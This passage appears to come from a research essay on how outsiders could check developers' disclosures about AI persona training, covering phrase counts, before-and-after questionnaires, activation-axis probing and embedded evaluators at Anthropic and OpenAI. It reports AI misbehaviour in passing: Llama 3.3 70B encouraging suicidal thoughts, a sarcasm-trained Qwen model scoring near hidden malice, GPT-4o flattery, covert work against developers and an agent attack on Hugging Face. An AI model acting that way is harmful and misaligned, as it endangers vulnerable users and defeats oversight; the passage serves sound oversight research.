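Ferrow has not released its governing text, data or weights, but its column would still change how researchers interpret their results. If Ferrow 3 expressed uncertainty about consciousness, they would know that this was a training target. If the assistant had also become more agreeable than its predecessor, the new reward from user ratings would be an obvious possible cause. The entry on preferences, "no specific training", would interest a psychologist most, because a stable preference between tasks would then need some explanation other than deliberate training. The preference could still come from other training data, so the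 entry is a reason to investigate further and doesn't show that the preference arose independently of training.

The OLMo 2 column has different gaps, which concern the compilers' intentions. Ai2 has released the data and the checkpoints, so anyone can count the phrases and run the models, but the data doesn't show why a given sentence was included. A sentence denying feelings may be there because someone wanted the assistant to say it, or because it was part of a useful answer about something else. Choosing a whole dataset is weaker evidence of intention than choosing one sentence, though Šekrst treats every sentence in an instruction mixture as the result of a decision. Only the people who assembled the mixture can say why the sentence is there, and they could do so without releasing anything more.

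## How outsiders could check what a developer reports

The developer of Ferrow 3, the invented assistant, reports that it trained the model to express uncertainty about consciousness. If nobody can check that entry, the developer loses nothing by making it vague or flattering, and readers have no reason to trust a competitor's honest entry more. To check it, outsiders could ask for counts from the private training data or measurements from before and after post-training, test the released model themselves, or send someone into the company.

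### Counting phrases in private data

Researchers and developers would agree on a list of phrases, such as "as an AI language model" and "I don't have feelings". The developer, or a third party that both sides trust, would search each training dataset for these phrases and release only the number of matches per billion tokens.

The result depends heavily on what the developer treats as one set. Suppose it trains on 1,200 dialogues about the meaning of "I", each with 500 tokens and one listed phrase. Counted alone, the dialogues contain 1,200 matches in 600,000 tokens, or two million per billion. If the developer first mixes them into 10 billion tokens of programming exercises, the rate falls to about 120 per billion. Both figures are correct, so the developer would have to report small sets separately.

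The developer could also edit the data before the search. To guard against this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each file when training ends, before anyone picks the phrases. A hash is a short code that changes if someone alters the file, so the third party could confirm that it was searching the original. Someone would still have to compare the list of files with the training logs to check that the developer had listed them all.

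A more basic weakness is that a text search can miss passages that say the same thing in different words. Someone could replace "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" with "There is nobody in here to be sad" and teach a model much the same lesson without producing a match. People can vary the wording without meaning to hide anything, as researchers did in the Pangolin experiment when they deliberately used many paraphrases of one statement. A high match rate is therefore good evidence that a developer trained on such answers, but a rate of zero is weak evidence that it didn't. Keeping the list of search phrases secret until the day of the search would stop developers from rewording passages to avoid it, but the search would still miss ordinary differences in wording. A language model could sort passages by meaning instead, but outsiders would then need to know its error rate.

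Phrase counts also don't reveal rewards. The reward that led OpenAI's model to mention goblins was a scoring rule, so a search of human-written examples would have found nothing. A search of the model's own outputs during reinforcement learning could have caught the habit, but only if "goblin" had been on the list of search terms.

### Measuring before and after post-training

A developer has both the base model and the released assistant, so it can give them the same questionnaire and publish the difference without releasing any weights. This takes little work. Plisiecki and colleagues did it from outside, using open models and their Pinocchio Inventory, and needed only 120 answers from each model.

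Publishing only the difference between the base model's score and the released assistant's score would keep very little secret, because anyone could test the assistant and work out the base model's score. Publishing both scores reveals almost nothing more and makes the report easier to check, because outsiders can repeat the assistant's test. If they get a very different score under the same conditions, they have a reason to doubt the base model's score too.

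The company should also ask each model to answer as a typical person would. In a test of 41 assistants, the quarter least likely to claim distress scored 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a human. The quarter most likely to claim distress scored 0.54 and 0.58. The first group could therefore produce these claims but mostly did not when answering as themselves. Readers could compare both kinds of answer from before and after post-training to see whether training had changed the model's answers about people in general or only its answers about itself.

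A before-and-after comparison depends on which checkpoint counts as "before". If a company that starts by training on documents about its model's character, as Anthropic does, took its base measurement after that step, the comparison would miss part of the character training. The company could still truthfully say that it had tested the model before fine-tuning. The published result therefore has to include what the earlier checkpoint had already been trained on.

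Base models are also hard to test. Plisiecki and colleagues had to drop 11 of their 78 pairs of base and post-trained models because at least one model in each of those pairs didn't give enough valid answers. A developer that knows the questions can also train on them, so an outside party could hold back a second version of the questionnaire until the day of the test. This should work reasonably well, since scores on three versions with no sentences in common had a correlation of 0.84.

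### Testing the released model

Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's cooperation. The simplest test is to reword the questions and see whether the model still behaves as its developer reports. A single question is too unreliable for this. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated, for each item, how much more models differed when answering as themselves than when simulating a person. When they repeated the calculation with identical wording, the old and new values correlated at 0.54. The correlation was 0.39 with paraphrases and 0.11 with new questions about the same trait. Averages over a whole scale were far more stable.

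The models' ranking also changed considerably when the team asked them about their own functional counterpart of each state. Its correlation with the ordinary ranking was 0.60 for the distress scale and 0.43 for the scale of warmth and contentment. A developer that reports "the model expresses uncertainty" should therefore also report how it asked the model.

Tests like these can cast doubt on a disclosure more easily than they can support one. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that Ferrow 3 did or didn't receive the training its developer reports. They expect a model with this training to hedge in their test with a probability of 90%, and a model without it with a probability of 60%, since models also pick up hedging from other text. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability that the report is true then becomes:

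- if Ferrow 3 hedges: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%
- if it flatly denies being conscious: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%

Hedging raises the researchers' estimate from 50% to 60%, while a denial lowers it to 20%. Even a denial doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the training may have failed, as OpenAI's efforts against flattery did in GPT-4o.

With open weights, researchers can look inside the model as well. *The Assistant Axis* describes a way to measure how close a model is to its default persona at a given moment. The team wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as *jester* and *oracle*, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 answers from the model as its ordinary self. A judge model removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. The team then averaged the internal activations for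 each role and calculated:

axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation over all fully played roles

Projecting the activations from a new conversation onto this axis shows how far the model has moved from its usual character. In a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the Assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A result like this would contradict a developer's report that its model stays in character with vulnerable users.

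The method is much less useful for confirming how a character came about. In Gemma 2 27B, the default persona was close to traits such as *calm* and *methodical*. That would fit a report that Google had trained it to be calm, but also a calm character that came mostly from pretraining. When the team ran the tuned model's answers through Gemma's base version, the main dimensions separating the characters were nearly identical to those in the tuned model, so they probably existed before post-training. However, the base model was only processing answers that the tuned model had generated, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have been calm by itself. Only the developer can make this measurement on closed models.

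### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Someone who can read the training records doesn't have to guess from behaviour. A fairly modest precedent is the 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic. The reviewer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key staff. That kind of access would be enough to check most fields on a persona form. An auditor could read the list of training stages, look at a sample of the data and ask the people who ran the training whether the entry is right.

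In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to more than this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to take them in and give them access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, according to Anthropic, evaluators could observe training and talk to staff. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

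NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an arrangement of 15 October under which six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work with four organizations. The table shows how much of training their work covers.

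| Evaluator | Subject | Access to training |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Broad access to internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether training encouraged it | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions |
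| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and the model's outputs from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the alignment tests used after training | Many transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Outside assessors seem to have access to at least some post-training data at both companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as including "training and evaluation data" among the resources it gives assessors, depending on what each assessment needs. At Anthropic, the reported list of exclusions doesn't include training data, so METR can probably see it. But the list does include customer data, so METR might not be able to check any part of a persona that came from users' conversations or ratings.

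None of these evaluators is assigned to check how a model got its character, though. Apollo's assignment comes closest, and Hao and Ho's results would give Apollo good reason to look at training about shutdown or the meaning of "I". Nobody on the list has much reason to ask whether OpenAI trained a model to sound warm or deny having feelings.

Evaluators may also learn things they can't publish. At Anthropic, METR can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms, under which OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI could therefore request the redaction of an unpublished fact about persona training. An evaluator might still be able to state that a form's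 entries match the records, since those entries are already public.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a rule that would suit such a form. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A developer could likewise attest to each persona entry or decline to, and readers would know which entries it had declined.

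It is doubtful that OpenAI has kept its September promise. Transluce, whose pilot lasts six weeks, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge because the pilots are short, evaluators lack access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual team members. The independence of Anthropic's evaluators is also in question. The first one it named, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

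Even a fully independent team would struggle with the volume of material. Two METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Training data would pose the same problem, since even OLMo 2's small instruction mixture has 650 million tokens. An auditor checking a persona form would have to rely on samples and searches, and could miss a small set of important examples.

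### When a true answer misleads

Readers could still get the wrong idea of a model even if an auditor confirmed every entry on its form. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous manuscript, examines how character training affects values that the constitution didn't target. The team took the 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had trained, each on a different constitution, and scored each version on all 11 constitutions.

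The models answered moral dilemmas without seeing the constitution on which they would be judged. Another model from the same group, which also included three commercial assistants, chose which of two answers fitted that constitution better. The team combined these choices into a score for each model, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves, and converted the scores to Elo points:

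change in Elo = 400 × log₁₀(trained model's score / original model's score)

Training mostly worked as intended, with models gaining an average of 156 points on their own constitutions. But the model trained to be sarcastic also gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, which rewards hidden malice, while the model trained on that constitution gained 115. By the formula, their scores were 2.2 and 1.9 times the original model's. The difference between them is small and may not mean much, but it is striking that the sarcastic model scored close to the one trained for hidden malice.

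If a developer had released this model and reported "character training: yes, towards sarcasm", an auditor would have found the constitution and the matching data and confirmed the entry. Readers would have expected a model that makes dry jokes, and would not have learned from the form that it was also malicious.

Every constitution except the one for goodness itself had the side effect of lowering the model's goodness score, even the one meant to make it loving. The team attributes this to Qwen's original post-training, which had already made the model about as good as it could get by this measure, so further training could mostly only lower the score. Even training on the goodness constitution added only 15 points.

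Outsiders could easily miss such effects. When the team put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's system prompt instead of training on it, sarcasm was no longer linked with misalignment, apparently because the judges took the sarcasm for an act. A researcher who pasted a developer's published constitution into an open model would therefore have seen nothing wrong. Prompts can also hide what training did. A loving system prompt suppressed most of the misaligned and sarcastic traits in the model trained on misalignment, so testing a product with a friendly prompt may reveal little about the weights.

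The manuscript covers one small model. Its misaligned versions were among the judges, and the team admits this may distort the scores. The dilemmas all concern AI risk, where a sarcastic answer may easily seem malicious. The exact numbers may not carry over to commercial assistants, but the general problem probably does, since the goblins were also a side effect.

A developer could partly address this by measuring before and after training with a broad questionnaire that covers traits the developer never meant to change. It would have to test the checkpoint it releases. When the team followed the training on the loving constitution step by step, the scores for other traits kept shifting, so a measurement from halfway through would have described a somewhat different character.
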